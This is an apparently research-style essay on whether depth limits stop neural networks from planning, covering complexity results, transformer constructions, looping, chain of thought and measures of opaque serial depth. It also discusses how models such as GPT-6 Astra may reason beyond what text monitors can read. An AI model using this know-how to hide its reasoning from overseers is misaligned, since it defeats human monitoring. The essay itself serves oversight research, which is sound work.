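A feedforward network can often find a plan with far fewer layers than the plan has steps, so limiting its layers doesn't reliably limit how far ahead it can look. When it fails to find such a plan, the obstacle may be too few neurons rather than too few layers.

### Why a limit on depth needs a limit on size

Complexity theory models a computation as a *circuit*, a set of simple operations, called gates, connected by wires without loops. The circuit's *size* is the number of gates, and its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. If every gate had its own processor, the depth would be the time the computation takes.

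If gates can take any number of inputs, a limit on depth alone rules out almost nothing. For example, the lookup table for the tree with eight leaves becomes a two-layer circuit, with 256 gates in the first layer, one for each row, and a single gate in the second that outputs the turn for the matching row. Any other table also fits into two layers, but each additional on-off input doubles the number of rows. To exclude such tables, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a network's depth as the smallest depth of any circuit of *polynomial* size that computes the same function, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of weights.

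A transformer layer mostly multiplies, adds up and compares numbers. A *threshold gate*, which outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, can take any number of inputs, and a few layers of such gates can add up a long list of numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a threshold circuit of depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d$$

can simulate a transformer with $d$ layers, where $d_\oplus$ is the depth needed to add up the numbers. They assume that for an input of $n$ tokens, each number in the network has a precision of about $\log n$ bits. Since $n$ doesn't appear in the formula, the circuit gets wider for longer inputs but never deeper.

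The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. If a problem lies outside TC⁰, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it at every input length (*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, 2026). Nobody has proved that path-finding lies outside TC⁰, so the argument that this limit applies to it relies on conjectures that most researchers believe.

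### The same world in a list and in shorthand

The difficulty of planning depends on how the problem is represented. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997) compared many variants in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* and found that some parallelize very well while others need exponential memory.

*STRIPS* is a standard language for describing planning problems. It describes a state by conditions that are true or false, such as "the door is open". An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some conditions true and others false. With $n$ conditions there can be up to $2^n$ states, so a short description can define a problem with a very large number of states.

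Plans can also be very long. Suppose 30 lamps in a row are all off, and the goal is to have them all on. The agent can switch on a lamp only when every lamp to its right is on, and doing so turns those lamps off. The row then counts up in binary, so the only plan has $2^{30}-1 = 1{,}073{,}741{,}823$ steps, although the problem has just 30 actions, one for each lamp.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. It stays this hard when every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. According to Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, its exact complexity is still unknown when each action has only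 one precondition and one effect. Some restricted problems are easy, including a slightly modified version of stacking blocks.

Bylander stresses that the results hold for any kind of planner, including reactive ones. Choosing only the first move of a shortest plan is no easier in general. Suppose one door leads to a STRIPS problem that may have no solution, and another leads to a row of lamps that takes more steps to switch on than any plan behind the first door could need. The shortest plan goes through the first door exactly when the problem behind it has a solution, so choosing the right door requires determining whether that problem is solvable.

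For transformers with a fixed number of layers, this exclusion doesn't depend on a conjecture. A computer can evaluate their circuits with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and a classic theorem shows that a computer can solve more problems with polynomial memory. So no such transformer can decide every STRIPS problem. But the theorem gives an engineer little reason to limit depth. If PSPACE-complete problems take more than polynomial time, as nearly everyone believes, ordinary planning programs can't solve all of them in reasonable time either.

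Bylander's argument that polynomial memory is enough also shows that depth is not the main obstacle. To test whether a plan of at most $N$ steps leads from one state to another, a program can try every state as the midpoint and check each half the same way. Each level halves the plan's length, so there are only about $\log_2 N$ levels, or 30 for the lamps. A circuit that tried all the midpoints at once would be fairly shallow but impossibly large.

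### When actions have uncertain results

A *Markov decision process* describes a world by listing its states and the probabilities and rewards for every action. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that finding the best policy for one is P-complete. A computer can solve this problem in polynomial time, but it is as hard as any other problem solvable in polynomial time. If polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows only like a power of $\log n$, where $n$ is the input size, could solve one P-complete problem, they could solve every problem solvable in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, though nobody has proved it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a shallow network would have difficulty planning much in one forward pass.

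That inference doesn't extend to worlds without chance, because Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that parallel computers can solve the deterministic cases very fast. In a deterministic world, a planner can summarize a stretch of the journey with one number, the length of the best route between two states, and can join two stretches by adding their lengths. With random outcomes, the best action early on depends on how good every possible later state is, and nobody knows a compact way to summarize a long stretch for all of those possibilities at once.

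The result also assumes that the description of the world is part of the input. If a network trains in one unchanging world, someone can compute the best policy beforehand and store it as a table with one action for each listed state. A shallow network can implement that table, which is no larger than the list of states. Limited depth matters only when the network faces a new world at run time, such as an unfamiliar maze or street map.

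The 1987 paper proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the agent can't observe the full state. It also concludes that an agent with polynomial time and memory at run time most likely can't act optimally in all such problems, however much computation went into its policy beforehand. Longer training therefore probably can't make an amortized policy optimal in all of them.

### A thousand steps in ten rounds

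In a deterministic world with a list of states, a planner can find long routes quickly by doubling. Let $D_\ell(i,j)$ be the length of the shortest route from state $i$ to state $j$ that has at most $2^\ell$ steps, or infinity if there is none. The street map gives $D_0$, and each round computes

$$D_{\ell+1}(i,j) = \min_k\big[D_\ell(i,k) + D_\ell(k,j)\big].$$

The formula tries every state $k$ as a meeting point between two shorter routes. For a street with nine junctions in a row, the first round finds all routes of up to two steps, the second finds those of up to four, and the third finds those of up to eight, which is the length of the street. Computer scientists call this method *repeated squaring* because each round combines a table with itself, as in squaring a matrix. It finds a route of length $T$ in about $\log_2 T$ rounds, so ten rounds are enough for 1,000 steps and 20 for a million.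 The agent then moves to the neighboring junction with the shortest remaining distance.

This is planning, because the method works out where actions lead before it chooses one. It is also retargetable, since it accepts any destination on the map. Its drawback is the amount of computation in each round. With $N$ states there are $N^3$ combinations of start, meeting point and end, or a billion for 1,000 junctions, although a network can compute them all in parallel. The lamps would need only 30 rounds, but each would involve about $10^{27}$ combinations.

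Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can use this method to decide whether a route exists between two points of a graph. Their construction repeats a block of two layers. One layer checks, for every $i$, $k$ and $j$, whether known paths lead from $i$ to $k$ and from $k$ to $j$, and the next checks whether any $k$ works. With the layers that prepare the input and read out the answer, a graph of $n$ points needs

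$$18 + 2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$$

layers. A transformer with 32 layers, a common depth for small language models, can thus handle any graph of up to 128 points. With 80 layers the limit is 2.1 billion points.

The 80-layer figure doesn't account for the size of the computation. For $n$ points, the construction adds $n^3$ blank tokens to the input as a workspace, which is about 2 million tokens for 128 points and $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion. The proof also assumes a simplified form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring positions.

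Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, even if its width grows polynomially with the input. If path-finding lies outside TC⁰, as researchers expect, then a transformer of any fixed depth must fail on large enough graphs, and this extra width can't replace the missing layers.

They also measured the effect of depth in trained transformers. Each network read a sequence of shuffles of five items and, after each shuffle, had to output the combined result of all the shuffles so far. A planner faces a similar task when it predicts where a given sequence of actions will lead. For networks of width 512, the best runs fitted $d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8$, where $n$ is the longest sequence that a network with $d$ layers handled with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling the length therefore took about five more layers, while doubling the width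 of a six-layer network added only about seven shuffles. By these fits, a 24-layer network can handle about 310 shuffles, and a six-layer network twice as wide can handle about 30.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training may produce different ones. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer in which each layer triples the distance covered. With $L$ layers, it can determine whether two points are connected in any graph where the shortest route between connected points is at most $3^L$ steps. They proved that this limit is exact for networks without negative weights, since every such network makes an error on some graph with a shortest route of $3^L+1$ steps.

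In a first experiment, ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random graphs with 20 points were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but got almost none right when the graph consisted of two separate chains of ten points. The longest route in a chain has nine steps, which is within the two-layer limit of $3^2 = 9$, so depth should not have been the problem. According to the theory, the networks failed because they relied on a heuristic that predicts a connection when both points have many neighbors.

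Ye and colleagues trace the heuristic to the training data. When many of the graphs contain routes longer than the network can follow, the search algorithm gets them wrong, and training strengthens the neighbor-counting rule instead. When the researchers removed those graphs, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned the search algorithm. A limit on depth therefore still allows search, and it can make heuristics more likely only when training problems exceed it.

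Other experiments found that learning depends on the type of graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids and poor generalization on separate chains. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, even the networks that learned to search often merged smaller sets of reachable points than they could have, so they didn't search as far as their depth allowed.

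### Working backwards from a goal

On a street map, every action is a step from one point to another. In many other planning problems, an action can change how several objects relate. Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, asked how large a network has to be to choose good actions in such problems. A *relational neural network* stores numbers for single objects, pairs and sometimes larger groups, and applies the same weights to every group of the same size, so it can take any number of objects as input. Graph neural networks and transformers are both relational neural networks. A network's *breadth* is the number of objects in the largest group it can represent. In this paper, the network also receives a goal and outputs the next action.

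The method behind the paper's results is *goal regression*, which starts from the goal and asks what the last action must be. Suppose block C lies on A, A lies on B, and the goal is to have nothing on B:

1. The last action must be to lift A off B. This requires that nothing is on A and that the hand is empty.
2. C is on A, so clearing A becomes a subgoal. The action for it is to lift C off A.
3. Nothing is on C and the hand is empty, so the agent can lift C now. This is its first action.

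*Serialized* regression works on the preconditions one at a time in a fixed order. After lifting C, for example, the agent has to empty its hand without putting C back on A. The *width* $k$ of a problem is the largest number of earlier conditions a planner has to protect in this way while working on the next. It is 1 for the blocks and 0 for a simple delivery problem. If the problem has $N$ possible facts, such as "C is on A", the search takes time proportional to about $N^{k+1}$. This holds only if the best plan for each subgoal can also form part of the best plan for the whole problem.

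Mao and colleagues prove three theorems on how to turn such a search into a network. Here $T$ is the number of steps in the shortest plan, and $\beta$ is the largest number of objects in any one fact (the fact "C is on A" involves two). $O(T)$ means at most a constant times $T$.

| Method built into the network | Depth | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Plain backward search, holding up to $m$ subgoals together | $O(T)$ | $\beta m$ |
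| Serialized backward search | $O(T)$ | $(k+1)\beta$ |
| Serialized search with a rule selector | $O(d\,D_r)$ | $\max(B_r, \beta)$ |

In plain backward search, each layer holds all the sets of subgoals that are a certain number of steps from the goal, and the next layer goes back one step further. These sets may grow with every step, so the breadth can become enormous. Serialization keeps the breadth small if the width is small, but the depth still grows with the length of the plan.

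A *rule selector* picks the right action and the order of its preconditions from the current state, without trying alternatives. The selector has depth $D_r$ and breadth $B_r$, and the tree of subgoals has $d$ levels. If each action leaves about $b$ subgoals that need further work, the tree contains roughly $b^d$ actions, so $d$ is about $\log_b T$. With two such subgoals per action, ten levels are enough for a plan of about 1,000 steps. In the block example, only one subgoal at a time needs further work, so $d$ grows with the height of the pile.

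The selector can be a set of rules that a person writes or a network learns. A policy with such a selector combines planning with heuristics, since it works out a sequence of subgoals but uses stored rules to choose each one. Mao and colleagues think small selectors may not exist when resources such as free space are scarce, as in Sokoban.

### Shallow policies on larger problems

To test the theory, Mao and colleagues trained networks of breadth 2 on problems with about ten objects, then tried them on larger ones. In *Assembly3*, the agent has to select an object of type A, then a type B object that matches the A, then a type C object that matches the B. To choose the right A, it must check that a matching B exists and that this B has a matching C. In *Logistics*, a truck has to reach a city by roads that don't always allow a return. In *Blocks World*, the agent has to clear a given block.

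| Task and measure | Layers | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly3, success rate | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Assembly3, success rate | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logistics, success rate | 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Logistics, success rate | 3, 7 and 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blocks World, average plan length | 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Blocks World, average plan length | 4, 6 and 8 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

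In Logistics, the two networks had the same number of layers on small maps and did equally well. With 30 or 50 cities, the three-layer network usually failed, while the network whose number of layers grew with the map always succeeded.

In Blocks World, both networks reached the goal every time, because an agent that keeps putting free blocks on the table will eventually uncover the right one. But with 50 blocks, the shallow network took about 4.5 times as many steps as the deeper one. A depth limit like this one would make the policy take more steps without stopping it from reaching its goal, so measuring only success would not reveal the effect.

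The three theorems are upper bounds. Each constructs a network that solves a problem, which shows that a certain depth and breadth are enough. None proves that a smaller network would fail, so they can't establish that any limit on depth rules out planning. In Logistics, for example, goal regression needs a number of layers proportional to the length of the route, but repeated squaring needs a number proportional only to the logarithm of that length. Repeated squaring has to consider three cities together, and a network of breadth 2 can't represent such triples. A network of breadth 3 could, and might find the same routes with far fewer layers.

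Lower bounds on depth exist for some architectures. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) restates one for graph networks that pass information only along a graph's edges. These networks need a depth that grows as a power of the graph's size to decide whether the graph is connected. Transformers need only logarithmic depth because attention can carry information directly between any two positions. We therefore can't tell much about how far a network can plan from its number of layers unless we also know how information moves through it.

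### Chess lines and the width of a layer

Theorems about growth don't determine how much a fixed-depth network can do on problems of ordinary size. In chess, for example, a position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead $p$ *plies* (moves by either player) means considering about $35^p$ lines of play.

| Plies | Lines with all 35 moves | Lines with 3 moves per position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 9 |
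| 4 | about 1.5 million | 81 |
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 729 |

To choose a move, a full search works back from the final positions, alternately taking the best value over the player's own moves and the worst over the opponent's replies. With gates that can compare 35 numbers, this takes one layer per ply. Six plies would need six such layers, plus others to compute and evaluate the final positions. A 15-layer network might be deep enough for this, but it is too narrow to hold 1.8 billion final positions, so its width rules out full lookahead long before its depth does.

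Learned pruning loosens both limits. If heuristics pick out three promising moves in every position, a six-ply search contains 729 lines, fewer than a full search of two plies. But the network will then miss any plan that begins with a move its heuristics reject. A stored pattern can also save layers, because a network that recognizes a position as a forced checkmate in two doesn't have to work through those moves.

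A network can save more computation by merging lines that lead to the same position. A city has far more routes than junctions, and repeated squaring stores only one number for each pair of junctions. The Sokoban network likewise extends its routes square by square without listing them. Cruz found signs that Leela's network processes lines of up to seven plies. A full search to that depth would cover 64 billion lines, so whatever computation produces those signs must be highly selective.

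Very shallow networks can keep much of their skill. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, a two-layer transformer solved more than half of the chess puzzles. Even two layers allow some comparison of moves and replies.

### What the limit excludes under each definition

A depth limit rules out some kinds of planning that would work on problems of any size. No transformer with a fixed number of layers can decide every STRIPS problem. If the standard conjectures are right, none can find paths in arbitrarily large graphs either. Under the same conjectures, planning in explicitly listed worlds with random outcomes would remain out of reach in general even if the number of layers grew with the logarithm of the input size. But a limit of 32 layers rules out path-finding only in graphs with more than 128 points, and many harmful plans could involve fewer states than that.

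Limited depth rules out algorithms that take many serial steps. The serial search of the depth-5 tree may visit 63 nodes one after another, so a 32-layer network can't run it if each visit takes a layer. The same network can run the circuit that compares all 32 leaves in five layers. The limit therefore rules out the serial search but not a parallel version that chooses the same turn.

A depth limit is even weaker as a way to exclude a planner's behavior. A network can act exactly as a perfect planner would on problems below the size limit. It must sometimes choose differently on larger problems, but it may still reach its goal, as the shallow policy in Blocks World did. An engineer would have to remove nearly all the layers to rule out even two steps of lookahead. The one-layer network in Assembly3 comes close to a policy this limited, and it solved none of the problems with 50 objects.

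## Does the limit survive recurrence, written reasoning and outside search?

A limit on layers applies to one forward pass, but many deployed systems use more than one pass to choose an action. A designer can run the same layers several times, have the network write out intermediate steps and read them back, feed its activations back in as input, or call the network repeatedly from a search program. All of these add serial steps without adding layers, so they can allow planning that the limit rules out for a single pass.

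### Running the same layers again

A *looped transformer* sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. If it runs all $L$ layers $k$ times, it has the serial depth of a network with $kL$ layers. The path-finding construction by Merrill and Sabharwal suits this design because most of it repeats one two-layer block, which a looped network would need to store only once. The construction's workspace still grows with the map, so looping doesn't remove the limit on width.

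Looping makes learned lookahead possible over longer distances, and retargetable search too if the goal is part of the input. It may also make both easier to learn, because a loop can reuse one copy of a routine. An ordinary transformer has to learn the routine again in each layer, as NicholasKees and janus noted. Looping doesn't add explicit search, since nobody has programmed a procedure that generates and compares candidates. A bag of heuristics could also use the extra passes.

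Recurrence can also run from one token or move to the next, as in the Sokoban agent, so that the chain of steps grows with the length of the episode. But recurrent code doesn't always mean a long serial computation. In Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, each layer updates its state $h$ by a rule of the form

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t,$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ don't depend on $h$. Two updates in a row combine into one of the same form:

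$$h_{t+1} = (a_{t+1}a_t)\,h_{t-1} + (a_{t+1}b_t + b_{t+1}).$$

Mamba's state updates are linear, so a computer can merge them in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, getting through 1,000 tokens in about ten rounds. For this reason, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) counts Mamba models as only moderately deeper than comparable transformers, even though Mamba models usually run one token at a time. The Sokoban agent's updates are nonlinear, so they can't be merged this way.

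### Reasoning in words and reasoning in numbers

Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps in text, before they answer. Each token they write becomes input for the next forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a standard transformer has no other way to pass information from its later layers back to its earlier ones.

The serial search of the depth-5 tree was too long for a single pass through 32 layers, but the same network could do it by writing out the steps. At each step it would read its notes, work out which node comes next, and add a line such as "third fork, left: 0, go back". It would need only enough layers to handle one visit at a time, with the rest of the search recorded in the notes. Written reasoning makes both learned lookahead and retargetable search possible again, for any goal that the prompt can describe. Although anyone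 can read the steps, this is still learned rather than explicit search by the definitions used here, because the procedure came from training.

Meta's COCONUT method omits the words and feeds the network's final activations back in as the next input. This allows the same kinds of planning as written reasoning, but it differs in two ways that could matter for search. First, a token is one item from a fixed list, while a vector of several thousand numbers can represent several possible continuations at once, so a single step could extend more than one branch. Second, gradients can pass through continuous states, unlike the choice of a token, so training can adjust each state to be more useful to the next step. Neither difference is evidence that a trained network uses its continuous states to plan.

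### A search program around the network

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, and Leela Chess Zero, which follows the same approach, call a network from inside a tree search. In each round, or *simulation*, the program starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The network then gives probabilities for the moves available there and an estimate of who is winning, and the program uses this estimate to update the average value of every move on the path. On the way down, it picks the move $a$ with the highest

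$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ is the probability the network gave it, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the program has tried it, $N(s)$ is the total for all moves in that position, and $c$ sets how much the program explores.

Suppose $c = 1$ and the program has run 16 simulations. It has tried a quiet move 15 times, with $P = 0.9$ and $Q = 0.5$, and a sacrifice once, with $P = 0.1$ and $Q = 0.6$. The quiet move scores $0.5 + 0.9 \times 4/16 = 0.725$ and the sacrifice scores $0.6 + 0.1 \times 4/2 = 0.8$. The program therefore tries the sacrifice next, although the network gave it a low probability. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has tried most often.

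This is explicit search, and it works even if the network contains no lookahead. For example, the neuron that added up votes missed a 9 on the right of the tree because four 3s on the left outvoted it. Suppose a program follows all eight routes and gives the neuron one leaf at a time. The neuron's total is then the value of that leaf, so the program finds the 9 and turns right. The system as a whole now plans, although the network is still a bag of heuristics with the same weights. If the program also lets a user specify which leaf counts as the goal, the system is retargetable.

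An outer search also removes the limit on serial depth. A 15-layer network called 400 times in a row runs 6,000 layers.

An engineer can easily check that a network alone does "no explicit search" by reading the code for one forward pass and confirming that it is a fixed series of operations with no procedure for generating and comparing actions. To check the claim for a deployed system, she also has to read every program that calls the network or acts on its output. For example, Stockfish chose some of the moves in the online games of the chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues built, and someone who inspected only the transformer would have missed this.

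Language-model assistants are harder to check because many can run code. An assistant may contain no search program when the engineer inspects it, then write and run one during a task, so she also has to check what the system is allowed to run. Even a complete inspection rules out only explicit search, because the code for a forward pass doesn't reveal what the weights have learned.

### Counting the steps that nobody can read

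Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *opaque serial depth* as a measure of how much serial computation a system can do without producing anything a person could read. They treat the whole run as one large circuit, in which the outputs of each forward pass connect to the inputs of later ones. They then mark the points that people can interpret, such as the tokens in a chain of thought. For each of these points $u$, let $f^u_\theta$ be the function that computes it from earlier interpretable points. The opaque serial depth is then

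$$\max_u\ \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits that compute $f^u_\theta$ and $P$ over the paths through $C$.

The number of gates in $C$ must be polynomial in the number of the network's weights, which rules out lookup tables. For an input of $n$ numbers, a table has a depth of about $n$ but a size that grows exponentially with $n$. In today's transformers, $n$ is usually much larger than the network's depth, so a table would not be shallower anyway. But a table could be shallower than a network that computes for a very long time on a short input, and without the size condition, that computation would count as no deeper than a lookup.

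A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger, or it may apply a simple function to one number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

1. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero. This takes 2 steps.
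2. In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them up in pairs (2 steps) and sets negative results to zero (1 step). This takes 4 steps.
3. The output neuron multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them up, which takes 3 steps.

The total is 9. Real networks add up thousands of numbers at a time, so their totals are much larger. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds of $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ steps for the 1-billion-weight model and $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ for the 27-billion-weight model, where $T$ is the number of tokens. At the longest text each model accepts, the bounds are 4,490 and 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smaller model's bound and 20 to the larger's.

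Other architectures behave very differently. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the number of activations per token, and $T_{\text{cot}}$ is the number of reasoning steps. The last column gives the longest unreadable path for 50 layers and 10,000 tokens. The value for continuous states counts all 10,000 tokens as reasoning steps.

| Architecture | Growth of the bound | Layers or recurrent steps on the path |
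|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ | 50 |
| Recurrent network | $O((L+T)\log D)$ | up to 10,050 |
| Transformer that reasons in continuous states | $O(L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$ | 500,000 |
| Any network with a lasting memory of unreadable activations | No bound from $L$, $T$ and $D$ | No fixed limit |

A path through the recurrent network can move up through the layers or along the text, so its maximum length grows with the number of layers plus the length of the text. With continuous states, every reasoning step passes through all the layers again, so the maximum length grows with the number of layers times the number of reasoning steps.

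### Why a high bound doesn't show planning

An upper bound on depth limits how long a chain of computation can be, but the network may not use a chain that long, because a shallower circuit may compute the same function. Finding the shallowest one is probably intractable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program to calculate bounds. For the largest Gemma 3 model it gives 14,856, which is 27% more than their calculation by hand because the program misses some ways to shorten the circuit.

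The program computes the bound from the architecture alone, so a network with random weights gets the same bound as a trained one. A trained network could also use its depth for a long series of heuristics that build on one another.

A low bound doesn't rule out planning either, unless it is extremely low. The seven-gate circuit that chooses the best turn has a depth of 3 by this measure, and the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is about 1,500 times that. Opaque depth can also stay low while a system plans at length in writing, because each readable token resets the count. The measure is meant to show only how much reasoning a model could do without putting it into readable text.

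Researchers disagree about which bounds would be useful even for that purpose. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* recounts Fabien Roger's proposal to count a model as relying primarily on text if no more than 100,000 serial operations pass without going through words. He estimated that one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so this bound would allow 250 loops. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, objected that a bound on depth achieves little unless it is very low, according to the circuit complexity experts he has asked. Roger's figure of 400 also can't use the same counting rule as the 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a far smaller model than GPT-3, and comparisons are only meaningful between figures that do.

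### A version that developers can settle before training

Opaque serial depth depends on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from the text it produces, or judging by what training rewarded. The first option requires a trained model. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a more specific rule, first on a blog in September 2026 and then as a paper in November. Their rule needs only the architecture, the training plan and the way the developer intends to run the model. They call the result *NLS depth*, for the depth between points that are rooted in natural language. A point qualifies under these conditions:

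- In pre-training, the model learned to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Its possible outputs are still the tokens that got their meaning from that training, apart from a few with assigned meanings, such as a marker for the end of a text.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a different type of data, such as a code for its own activations.

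Ordinary later training doesn't change a point's status, even if the model's written reasoning becomes hard to follow. The measure can therefore be settled in advance, but a model with garbled reasoning can still have a low NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues accept this and recommend tracking readability separately. They also replace the polynomial size limit with a fixed limit of $10^{26}$ gates, because "polynomial" has a clear meaning only for a growing family of networks.

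For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ activations per token and a text of $S$ tokens, they estimate

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

For a model with 60 layers, 4,096 activations and 131,072 tokens, this gives $60 \times (48+17+17) = 4{,}920$. Running all the layers four times per token would raise it to 19,680, and taking 1,000 reasoning steps in continuous states would raise it to 4.92 million. Sheffield and colleagues report that no openly available model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

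They apply the measure to a whole AI system, including any memory it keeps and other agents it exchanges messages with, but not to computers it uses through tools. If an assistant sends an address to a route planner, its NLS depth stays the same, although the deployed product now uses explicit search. Such a depth limit therefore can't replace the check for outside search.

### One model with two depths

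Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows how much the result can depend on what counts as readable. It is a *text diffusion model*, which starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and a vector for each position. This vector is the average of all token vectors, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token, so it can represent several candidate tokens at once.

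*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth both ways. If the vectors count as unreadable, the upper bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times the 21,235 of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they count as readable, the upper bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The larger bound assumes that the model runs all 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16.

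To test whether the vectors are readable, the researchers removed most of the information in them. Keeping only the eight most probable tokens at each position, or only tokens with a probability above 3%, didn't reduce performance on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most of the tokens above the 3% threshold were guesses at the final text or close to it. The top eight included many that were hard to interpret, probably because the first token often had nearly all the probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

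Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless assign DiffusionGemma a high depth, because its vectors don't meet their conditions. They also expect such methods of interpretation to work less well on larger models. The dispute is about how much of the model's computation people could follow. The computation itself, and the planning it could do, are the same under either figure.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

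At the start of September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, reports that part of the model uses this technique, which he identifies as recurrent depth, also called looped layers. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited the technique's use to keep the model's reasoning legible.

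OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a narrower statement. He wrote that the depth of the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so his statement doesn't reveal the current models' actual depth. He neither confirmed nor denied looping, but promised to share more about the architecture later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, doesn't mention the architecture, but says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

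The cause of that decline is disputed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributes it to more capable models rather than "architecture changes". Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, treats the looped design as a rumor and argues that reusing layers adds computation before the next token, just as a larger model would, but doesn't in itself suppress written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear, but think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

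If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from the depths that continuous reasoning would allow, but a factor of two could still matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of task that models could do without written reasoning. At that rate, twice the layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The post warns that the experiments had several confounders and that loops probably help less than new layers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon* measured Astra directly and reports that it scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks without written reasoning, while GPT-5.5 reached that level on four. These scores measure ability, not whether the model looks ahead or relies on heuristics.

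Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, raised another problem with Pachocki's statement. The developer of a looped model might be able to keep the number of loops low now and raise it later with little or no retraining. A guarantee based on depth would then have to cover every number of loops the developer could choose.

OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviewed its safety documentation in November. That month, Sheffield and colleagues still wrote only that "some reporting suggests" the original Astra has a looped design. They think the original model may be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, because those may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

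## Can limits on size, memory, goals or policy form rule planning out?

Besides a network's depth and recurrence, an engineer can limit how much it stores, what it remembers between steps, which inputs it receives and what form its policy takes. Most of these limits still allow some planning, and a limit on size may encourage it.

### Why a smaller network might plan more

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training tends to produce search when it favors compact policies. Their example is a program that has to output the route through one long maze. If the maze has 10,000 junctions with three ways onward at each, a list of turns takes about $10{,}000 \times \log_2 3 \approx 15{,}850$ bits, or 2 kilobytes, while a simple path-finding program takes a few hundred bytes. Training that favored short programs might therefore produce one that searches, and this program would also solve other mazes,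 even though it was trained on only one.

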